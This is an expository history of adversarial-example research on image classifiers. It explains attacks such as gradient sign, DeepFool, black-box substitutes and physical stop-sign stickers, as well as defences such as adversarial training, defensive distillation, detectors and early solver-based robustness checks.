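In December 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the trouble comes from networks being too linear. Suppose a unit computes the weighted sum w·x of n pixel values, and an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lower every pixel with a negative weight by ε. If the weights have average size m, the sum grows by

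$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon m n, \qquad \text{where } \eta = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$$

No single pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect on the sum grows with the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the sum changes by 0.78. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the effects would cancel and the sum would typically change by about 0.03, which is why random noise is harmless.

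ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, and people carefully tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the near-linear part of the curve, because both choices make training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack designed for a linear model to work on deep networks too. Their fast gradient sign method treats the training cost J as linear around x and takes one step:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

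Here θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. The attack uses one gradient, which takes about as much computation as a single training step on that image, whereas the L-BFGS attack solves a series of optimisation problems.

On the example network at (1, 0.5), the step lowers only x₂, as the 2013 evasion attack did. The score becomes s = 2(0.5 − ε) = 1 − 2ε, so the class changes only when ε reaches 0.5. For ε = 0.3, the step lands on the worst point in the square because the network is linear along the step's whole path. Larger networks are not generally linear along the whole path.

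With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of a linear softmax classifier on MNIST to 99.9 per cent. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. When images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, were altered with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15 per cent of them.

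People can easily see a change of a quarter of the full range in every pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues justify a change this large by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits. But it is about four times the average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed for their own MNIST networks, so the new attack is faster partly because it uses larger perturbations.

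### The first adversarial training

An obvious defence is to add adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this on a small MNIST network, using a pool of adversarial examples that they continually refreshed with new ones. Error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for weight decay alone, but they did not report error on attacked digits. They saw an improvement only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. The L-BFGS attack was too slow for larger experiments.

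The one-step attack made it practical to generate new adversarial examples throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of the ordinary cost and the cost after an attack:

$$\tilde{J} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, J\big(\theta,\ x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\ y\big)$$

They also enlarged the maxout network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. With adversarial training, the larger network's error on ordinary test digits averaged 0.78 per cent over five runs, compared with 1.14 per cent without it. Error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. When the network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent.

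Training with random noise of the same maximum size was not an effective substitute, and left the error at 86.2 or 90.4 per cent depending on the kind of noise. Such noise has an average effect of zero on a weighted sum, so it seldom produced difficult training examples.

The 17.9 per cent figure comes from the same one-step attack that the network had trained on. Another attack with the same limit on the size of the change could cause more errors, and later researchers trained against attacks that take many steps. Examples made for the original network gave a similar error on the new one, 19.6 per cent. This is some evidence that the defence had not merely hidden the gradient, although these examples also came from the one-step method.

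### Why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets", so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, but so densely scattered that one lies near virtually every image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers among the reals. The comparison cannot be exact, because every interval, however short, contains rational numbers, whereas some ball around an image, perhaps a tiny one, contains no adversarial examples if the network scores one class above all others for that image. This follows from their Lipschitz bound.

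Goodfellow and colleagues had better evidence against pockets. When they moved an image steadily further in the direction of their attack, the wrong class appeared and then persisted over a wide range of distances. If the errors lay in small pockets, the image would have kept entering and leaving them. Pockets also don't easily explain transfer, since there is no obvious reason for separately trained networks to have them in the same places. On the linear account, networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one usually causes errors in another.

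Under this account, a deep network and a linear classifier should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near particular points, on adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When the linear classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6 per cent of the time. For the RBF and maxout networks, the figure was 54.3 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but does not explain all of it.

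However, high dimension and linearity do not by themselves make a model fragile. For example, an attacker can fool a linear classifier that separates all-black images from all-white ones by average brightness only by changing every pixel by half the full range, whether the image has a hundred pixels or a million. A linear model is fragile only if it relies on patterns that differ very little between the classes. The argument about dot products does not explain why trained models rely on such patterns.

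In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues answered that the patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature g is useful if y·g(x) is positive on average over images x. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst small perturbation of each image, and non-robust otherwise. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will learn non-robust features along with robust ones.

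To test this, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks like recognisable pictures with random labels. But a new network trained on it classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, they chose each new label according to the old one, so that all the dogs, for example, might be relabelled as cats. The labels were then consistently wrong for what the images showed, and the new network still scored 43.7 per cent.

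This result is hard to reconcile with the pockets explanation, because a second network should learn nothing about real photographs from meaningless quirks of the first. It fits the linear explanation well enough, because a perturbation that follows a model's weights also carries information about those weights. Ilyas and colleagues add that the weights reflect real regularities in the data, and that adversarial examples transfer between networks because different networks find the same regularities.

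Their account does not cover every adversarial example. They acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them separately. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether non-robust features are useful in the way that natural image features are. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises that paper as finding that they are not, and that they are shortcuts that help when a network learns from labels but not under other kinds of training. Researchers still use the framework, as in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026).

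A newer explanation is based on superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works because few features are active at once, so the interference between them is usually small. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that their interference adds up to a large false signal for another feature. This is similar to the 2014 argument about pixels, but applied to features.

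Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that had to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, also found that superposition was sufficient to create vulnerability in synthetic settings. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis showed only that robust versions had less superposition, which they estimated indirectly. They could not change superposition in such a network to see whether its robustness changed, so they could not tell how much of the vulnerability superposition explains.

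More than one of these explanations can be partly true. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features both because an attacker can flip them and because they interfere heavily with other features. The idea of scattered pockets has held up worst of these explanations. The others all attribute adversarial examples to many small, coordinated changes that add up along directions a network relies on, but they give different reasons why it relies on them. Gorton and Lewis say that no explanation is widely accepted, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still calls the origins of adversarial examples mysterious.

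### Confident answers to meaningless images

All of these attacks start from a real image and try to keep it looking the same. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) instead looked for images that would be unrecognisable to people but that a network would label with high confidence. They called these fooling images.

They used an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best image found so far for each class. It randomly changes one of these images and stores the result for any class where it scores higher than the current best. This needs only the target network's outputs. In one version, the algorithm changed individual pixels, and the images looked like television static. In the other, a small evolving network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns.

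For MNIST, both versions produced unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence. The ImageNet network was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence for static was 21.59 per cent, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99 per cent. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs. Some images also fooled other networks. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7 per cent of the images evolved to fool GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier.

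Some of the patterns shared features with the objects they were labelled as. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the evolutionary algorithm needs to produce only the features that distinguish a class, not a whole object. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people were given a choice of labels and guessed which one a machine had assigned to an adversarial image. They did much better than chance on most images, so "unrecognisable" is a little too strong.

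Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding fooling images to the training data as a separate class. On MNIST, 15 rounds of retraining did not help, because evolution produced new fooling images each time. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, made with the same pattern generator, into the class for fooling images. It had learned to detect the generator's style, which might not help against images made in another way.

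Goodfellow and colleagues thought the task did not require an evolutionary algorithm. They fed random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, and it gave some digit a probability above one half in 98.35 per cent of cases. An RBF network made no such errors. The inputs were not strictly images, because about two-thirds of the values in the noise lay outside the legal range for a pixel. The linear account still predicts the maxout network's errors, since a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data.

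Nguyen and colleagues gave the related explanation that a classifier learns only to divide the space of images among classes, so the region it assigns to "lion" can be far larger than the region that contains pictures of lions. They suggested that a generative model, which also estimates how probable an image is, might be harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one such model on digits altered by small perturbations, and it misclassified 97.5 per cent of them.

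Salvatore and colleagues have since tried to measure these regions. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network was more than 90 per cent confident in a chosen class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10. Across 18 networks, the number was lower for the more robust ones, down to about 250. Part of that correlation may come from the sampling. A fragile network becomes confident after a slight change, so its samples stay close to random noise, which varies in every dimension. Nearly all the samples looked like noise to a person, but a few from highly robust networks were recognisable, including a horse, a dog and a deer.

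## 2015 to 2017: stronger attacks, physical attacks and failed defences

At the end of 2014, an attacker could fool a deep network with the L-BFGS search, which took several seconds even for a handwritten digit, or with one gradient-sign step, which usually altered the image more than necessary. Either way, the attacker needed the network's weights, changed a large share of the pixels and fed the altered numbers directly to the network. By the end of 2017, researchers had published attacks that overcame each of these limitations. They had also published many defences, but several of the best known failed against attacks designed to beat them.

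### DeepFool and the distance to the boundary

A linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b has a flat boundary, and the shortest way across it is perpendicular:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applied this formula to deep networks by treating the network as linear at each step. The algorithm computes the score and its gradient at the current point, uses the gradient as w, moves to where the linear approximation reaches zero, and repeats until the class changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class and steps towards the nearest boundary. The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so the algorithm finally lengthens the whole perturbation by 2 per cent to cross it.

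On the example network at (1, 0.5), s is 1 and the gradient is (0, 2), so the step is (0, −0.5). It lands on (1, 0), the nearest point of class B. DeepFool does worse from (0.7, 0.8), where s is 1.5 and the gradient is (1, 1). The step lands on (−0.05, 0.05), which is in class B but 1.06 away. The nearest point of class B, (0.7, 0), is 0.8 away, but it lies past the kink at x₁ = x₂, where the gradient changes. DeepFool therefore gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation, as the L-BFGS attack does. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and not guaranteed to find the minimum.

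DeepFool's loop normally runs until the class changes, so the DeepFool paper reported the size of the perturbations instead of a success rate. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, the perturbations averaged 0.19 per cent of the image's L2 length, compared with 4.7 per cent for the gradient sign method. For one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations were only slightly smaller than those of L-BFGS, at 2.3 per cent against 2.4, but it took about a second per image instead of more than 50.

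Comparing DeepFool with the gradient sign method is somewhat unfair to the latter, which was designed for the max norm and had to fool 90 per cent of the images with a single ε. Even in the max norm, DeepFool's perturbations were only about a third to a half as large.

A weak attack can also give a misleading measure of how well a defence works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on gradient-sign examples and measured its robustness with both the gradient sign method and DeepFool as training went on. The gradient sign method exaggerated the effect of the retraining and missed an early loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

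### Changing only a few pixels

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues made large changes to as few pixels as possible. They measured a perturbation by the number of pixels it alters, usually called the L0 norm. They thought this would suit targets such as malware, where an attacker can't freely adjust every feature.

The attacker chooses a target class t. For each pixel i, let aᵢ be the rate at which brightening the pixel raises the score of t, and let bᵢ be the rate at which it raises the scores of all the other classes combined. The pixel's saliency is

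$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0 \\ a_i\,|b_i| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A pixel is useful only if brightening it makes the target class t more likely and the other classes less likely. Few single pixels do both, so the algorithm scores pairs, in which one pixel can make up for a small flaw in the other. It sets the best pair to full brightness, removes both pixels from the search, recomputes the saliencies and repeats until the network outputs t or 112 of the 784 pixels have changed.

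Papernot and colleagues tried to make a neural network classify each of 30,000 MNIST digits as each of the nine wrong digits. Of these 270,000 attempts, 97.10 per cent succeeded, and the successful ones changed 32 pixels on average, about 4 per cent of the image. The changes are visible as bright specks, so the researchers recruited 349 people online to check whether the digits were still readable. People correctly identified 95.3 per cent of the unaltered digits and about 90 per cent of the altered digits with fewer than 14.29 per cent of their pixels changed. Above that level, they correctly identified 71 per cent.

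### An attack that sees only labels

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (February 2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues attacked deep networks whose weights and training data they could not see. Lowd and Meek had already fooled spam filters using only queries, and Biggio and colleagues had attacked detectors of malicious PDFs using a substitute model. Papernot and colleagues added a way to train a substitute deep network from about a hundred examples.

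The attacker asks the target to label these examples, trains a substitute network F on the labels, and then enlarges the set:

$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \{\, x + \lambda\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)) : x \in S_\rho \,\}$$

Here O(x) is the target's label for x, and the gradient is of the substitute's score for that label. The attacker copies each example and shifts the copy by λ, usually 0.1, in a direction that changes the substitute's output quickly. The attacker then has the target label the copies, retrains the substitute and repeats the process. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

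The researchers tested the method on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers automatically and kept the models on its own servers. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and 36 hours later had access to a classifier with 94.97 per cent accuracy. Then, in the role of the attacker, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and enlarged this set to 6,400 images over six rounds. The resulting substitute classified only 67 per cent of MNIST test digits correctly, but when they used the gradient sign method at ε = 0.3 to alter test digits to fool it, MetaMind's classifier got 78.72 per cent of them wrong. Starting from 150 MNIST test digits instead of drawn ones raised this to 84.24 per cent. The researchers also made examples with simpler substitutes, and a model hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19 per cent of them and one hosted by Google 88.94 per cent.

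The MetaMind results depended on large, visible perturbations. When Papernot and colleagues attacked a network they had trained themselves, it misclassified 85.22 per cent of the altered digits at ε = 0.5, but only 22.35 per cent at ε = 0.25.

### Printed photographs, spectacle frames and road signs

Papernot and colleagues also altered a picture of a stop sign so that a network labelled it a yield sign. They noted that someone trying to fool a real car would have to alter the sign itself, perhaps with stickers or paint. The perturbation would then have to survive printing, changes in lighting and the car's camera.

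In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio altered ImageNet photographs to fool a network called Inception v3, printed them, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the network the new photographs. When they used the gradient sign method with changes limited to 16 grey levels out of 255, the network's first choice was wrong for about two-thirds of the photographed prints. They also introduced an iterative version of the method, which takes many small steps while keeping the total change within a set limit. The iterative version was the stronger attack on image files, but its finer perturbations were more likely to be lost in printing and photographing.

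Later that year, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames to fool face-recognition networks. The frames covered about 6.5 per cent of a face image. They chose the pattern by minimising the attack's loss over several photographs of the wearer, so that it would not depend on one pose. They added penalties for abrupt colour changes, which cameras capture badly, and for colours the printer could not reproduce. A network trained to recognise ten people identified a male researcher wearing the frames as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88 per cent of the images.

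In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that a moving car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles. They photographed printed adversarial stop signs from a range of positions, and the networks classified most of the photographs correctly. They suggested that the perturbations work only at certain scales, so a car's network would misclassify a sign only over a small range of distances.

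Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues replied the same month with *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They included the changes of viewpoint in the attack's objective:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here y is the class the attacker wants, t is a random transformation such as a rotation or a change in scale or lighting, T is the distribution of these transformations, and d measures how different the two transformed images look. Athalye and colleagues used this to design the surface pattern of a 3D-printed turtle. In photographs from many viewpoints, Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle 82 per cent of the time and gave a correct label only 2 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues' conclusion held for the attacks they tested, which had been optimised for a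 single view.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used a similar average over distances and angles in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, first posted in July 2017. They confined the perturbation to a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labelled the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every stationary test image and in 84.8 per cent of the frames they sampled from a moving car. However, they gave the classifier a picture already cropped to the sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in the scene. Lu and colleagues later ran two standard object detectors on these signs, and neither was fooled.

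### Defensive distillation

Distillation trains one network to imitate another. The second network learns from the first one's probabilities, such as 80 per cent for a seven and 20 per cent for a one, instead of from a single correct label. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a defence by giving both networks the same architecture and modifying the softmax, the function that converts the raw class scores Z into probabilities:

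$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}$$

Both networks train with a high "temperature" T, such as 100, and the second network then classifies new images with T = 1. Papernot and colleagues expected the second network to respond more smoothly to small changes in its input. In their tests, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on MNIST and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10. The gradients an attacker would follow shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also worked against the gradient sign method.

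That same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the tiny gradients resulted mostly from the large scale of the network's scores. A network that trains with its scores divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At T = 1, the scores are no longer divided by 100, so the softmax gives almost all the probability to one class.

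The example network shows why this stops an attack. If h₁ and h₂ are the scores, the probability of class A is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). At (1, 0.5), p is 0.73 and rises at a rate of 2p(1 − p) = 0.39 as x₂ increases. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change the class of any input, and the nearest point of class B is still (1, 0). But p becomes so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then 0, so an attack that follows it never changes the input.

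In gradient masking, a defence hides the gradient but leaves adversarial examples about as close to the original inputs as before. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives defensive distillation as an example.

When Papernot and colleagues tested distillation, they ran the saliency-map attack on the softmax probabilities, whose gradients had vanished. Running it on the raw scores avoids this problem, but the attack still fails because it counts every change in a score equally, even when the score is far too low to affect the answer. The distilled network's scores are 100 times larger, which makes this flaw much worse.

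Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T before the softmax and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack reached its target class on 96.4 per cent of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On a network without distillation, it succeeded on 86 per cent and changed an average of 45 pixels. Distillation clearly gave little protection, but these results do not show that it made the network easier to attack, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

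### The Carlini and Wagner attack

In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), published a more general attack that does not depend on the softmax. Its L2 version solves

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The function f measures how far the target class t's score is below the highest other score. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the two scores are equal. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t's score is higher by κ. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as (tanh w + 1)/2 and searches over w. The constant c multiplies the misclassification term, and the attack uses binary search to look for the smallest c that succeeds.

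On the example network at (1, 0.5), with B as the target and κ = 0, the attack minimises (x₂ − 0.5)² + 2c·x₂ while x₂ is positive. The minimum is at x₂ = 0.5 − c, so c = 0.5 moves the input to (1, 0). If both scores are 100 times larger, c = 0.005 gives the same result. Because the attack searches for c, it still works after the change of scale that made earlier attacks fail.

Using raw scores also helps on ordinary networks. A loss based on probabilities may be almost flat near the original image and steep near the adversarial one. Carlini and Wagner measured average gradients of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial image, so no fixed c could balance the loss against distance along the whole path. The quality of the results varied by a factor of three across the seven choices of f they compared.

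Their three versions, one for each norm, succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation. The average perturbations for randomly chosen target classes were:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Max norm | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

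Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the L2 distance nearly doubled, to 0.60. But across an image's 3,072 values, that is still a typical change of less than three grey levels out of 255.

In the original tests, raising the temperature had seemed to make networks consistently harder to attack. On MNIST, the saliency-map attack succeeded 91 per cent of the time at T = 1, 24 per cent at T = 5 and 0.5 per cent at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner found the same trend when they repeated the experiment with that attack. With their own L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was only −0.05. The original trend showed how quickly the saliency-map attack broke down as the temperature rose, but gave almost no information about where the decision boundary was.

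They also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary network, using a large κ so that the network misclassified them with high confidence, and then tried them on the distilled network. At κ = 40, essentially all of them transferred. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough. The same test works on any defence that hides its gradients.

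The saliency-map attack could not run on ImageNet, because scoring every pair of pixels would take about 2³⁶ operations per step. The new max-norm attack could make Inception v3 give any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

Carlini and Wagner advised anyone whose defence stops an attack to find out why the attack fails. The reason may be superficial, and a small change to the attack may be enough to get around it, as happened with distillation. Stopping one attack is weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker who knows about the defence can use a different one.

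### Ten detectors

Some defences tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Some used a second neural network, others applied statistical tests, and others blurred or randomised the input.

Carlini and Wagner first attacked the classifier as if the detector were not there, and six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than previously believed. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. They also tested attackers who knew the type of detector but not its parameters. These attackers trained a substitute detector and attacked that instead.

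One of the detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, adds an eleventh class to a ten-class network and trains the network to put adversarial examples in that class. On MNIST, it caught 98.5 per cent of attacks that were not designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the eleven-class network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 distance between the original and altered images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

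Another, by Gong and colleagues, trains a separate network D that outputs a positive score for inputs it considers adversarial. It caught 98 per cent of attacks that ignored it. Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier's scores Z to make a single network with an extra class:

$$G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z(x)_j$$

The other N scores are unchanged. When the highest of them is positive, the extra class scores highest exactly when D is above 0, so any input that G puts in an ordinary class has also passed the detector. They ran their usual attack on G, and it succeeded every time at an average distance of 2.31. They designed G to be mostly linear because attacking a detector directly with a more obvious loss function often made it look much stronger than it was.

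Neither of these detectors was claimed to work on CIFAR-10, and Carlini and Wagner found that detecting 70 per cent of attacks there meant rejecting 40 per cent of ordinary images. They warned against judging a defence on MNIST alone. On CIFAR-10, none of the ten detectors forced the attacker to make visible changes to an image.

### CleverHans

The attack library CleverHans, which Goodfellow and Papernot recommended in 2017, came out in 2016. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) explains how to run each attack and what it can do. To use DeepFool, for example, a researcher creates an attack object, calls its "generate" function and sets options such as the maximum number of iterations. The report notes that DeepFool cannot be used to make a network predict a chosen class. Two groups that use the same version and settings run the same attack,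 so a difference between their results is more likely to come from the defences.

Researchers could not tell from a shared library whether an attack suited a particular defence. Carlini and Wagner took their saliency-map code from CleverHans and made it 50 times faster without changing its accuracy. On distilled networks, the attack failed more often as the temperature rose. The code was correct, but the attack it implemented did not work with the distilled networks' enlarged scores. A researcher who relied on it would therefore have accepted a defence that had already failed.

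## 2016: the first solver-based robustness checks on deep networks

Defensive distillation had looked strong because its inventors tested it with an attack that failed for a superficial reason. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) raised a similar problem with tests of adversarial training. Researchers typically generated adversarial examples with one algorithm, retrained the network on them and then tested it with the same algorithm, so the network might have learned to resist only that algorithm.

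Bastani and colleagues used a constraint solver to estimate robustness because they wanted a measure that did not depend on any attack. Later in 2016, a group at Oxford used a solver to search exhaustively for adversarial examples. These networks had many thousands of hidden units, whereas NEVER had used a solver on a network with three.

### Three measures of robustness

The first measure is the distance from an input x to the nearest adversarial example, in the max norm:

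$$\rho(f, x) = \inf\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : f \text{ is not locally robust at } x \text{ at distance } \varepsilon\}$$

Bastani and colleagues call this pointwise robustness. It is the maximal safe radius under another name. The other two measures summarise it over many inputs, given a threshold ε beyond which changes no longer count:

$$\phi(f, \varepsilon) = \Pr_x[\rho(f,x) \le \varepsilon], \qquad \mu(f, \varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_x[\rho(f,x) \mid \rho(f,x) \le \varepsilon]$$

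Adversarial frequency, φ, is the share of inputs with an adversarial example within ε. Adversarial severity, μ, is the average distance from those inputs to their nearest adversarial example, so a smaller number is worse. If five images have distances of 2, 4, 18, 30 and 50 grey levels and ε is 20, the frequency is 60 per cent and the severity is 8 grey levels. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important, because a network with a low frequency is robust on most inputs.

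### Searching one linear piece

A solver can represent a ReLU exactly as a choice between two cases, active and inactive. With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, far too many to search in a deep network.

Bastani and colleagues searched only one combination of ReLU states. They required each ReLU to stay active or inactive, as it was for the original image. (Their printed formula for this step swaps the two outputs.) Within those limits, the network is a single linear formula, so finding the closest input with a different class becomes a linear program. This means minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, which standard software does efficiently.

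At (1, 0.5) in the example network, both ReLUs are active, so the linear program requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂, and uses the formula s = 2x₂. The closest point with s at or below 0 is (1, 0), so the estimate is 0.5. This happens to be the true distance, but the program has not proved that class A holds throughout the square within 0.3 of (1, 0.5), because its constraints exclude the corner of the square near (0.7, 0.8), where the second ReLU is inactive.

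The search can miss a nearby point of another class if that point lies outside the searched piece. At (−1, 0.5), both ReLUs are inactive, s is 0 and the class is B. s stays at 0 while both ReLUs are inactive, so a linear program that keeps them inactive and requires s to be positive has no solution. Yet (−0.74, 0.76), which is 0.26 away, is in class A.

The method therefore gives an upper bound on the distance, as an attack does. Any input it finds is a real adversarial example, but a closer one may lie outside the linear piece around the image. Bastani and colleagues searched only that piece because Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to linear behaviour. To save time, Bastani and colleagues also considered only the class with the second-highest score, so they could miss a closer example of a third class. Both shortcuts can lead only to overestimates of the distance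 and underestimates of the adversarial frequency.

### What the linear program found

Bastani and colleagues compared their method with the L-BFGS attack on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using MNIST and a threshold of 20 grey levels out of 255. Each method took about 1.5 seconds per image. Their linear program had taken more than two minutes until they started with only the equality constraints and added inequalities when a solution violated them.

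They also retrained LeNet for two rounds on adversarial examples from each method:

| Network | Accuracy | Adversarial frequency by L-BFGS | Adversarial frequency by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on L-BFGS examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on linear-program examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

For the original network, the linear program found more than five times as many vulnerable images as L-BFGS. The gradient sign method, with a step of 20 grey levels, found one adversarial example in the 10,000 test images. The true frequency of vulnerable images is at least 7.15 per cent, but the experiment sets no upper limit.

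Retraining on L-BFGS examples cut the frequency by a quarter as measured by L-BFGS, but hardly at all as measured by the linear program. This supports the complaint about judging a defence with the algorithm used to train it. The same complaint applies to the paper's own network, which was retrained on the linear program's examples and improved most on the linear program's measure. When L-BFGS was used as an independent check, that network's frequency fell only from 1.32 to 1.12 per cent.

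They then tested a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10, which took 10 to 15 seconds per image. Its adversarial frequency was 61.5 per cent and its severity was 2.82 grey levels, so the typical vulnerable image needed a change of about 1 per cent of the pixel range. Retraining reduced the frequency only to 59.6 per cent.

### DLV and the exhaustive search

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues aimed to rule out adversarial examples. Their tool, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), requires a region around an image in which a person would see the same class everywhere, and a family of manipulations, or changes that should not affect the class. Manipulations could represent scratches or a different camera angle, but in the experiments each one raised or lowered some chosen values by a fixed step.

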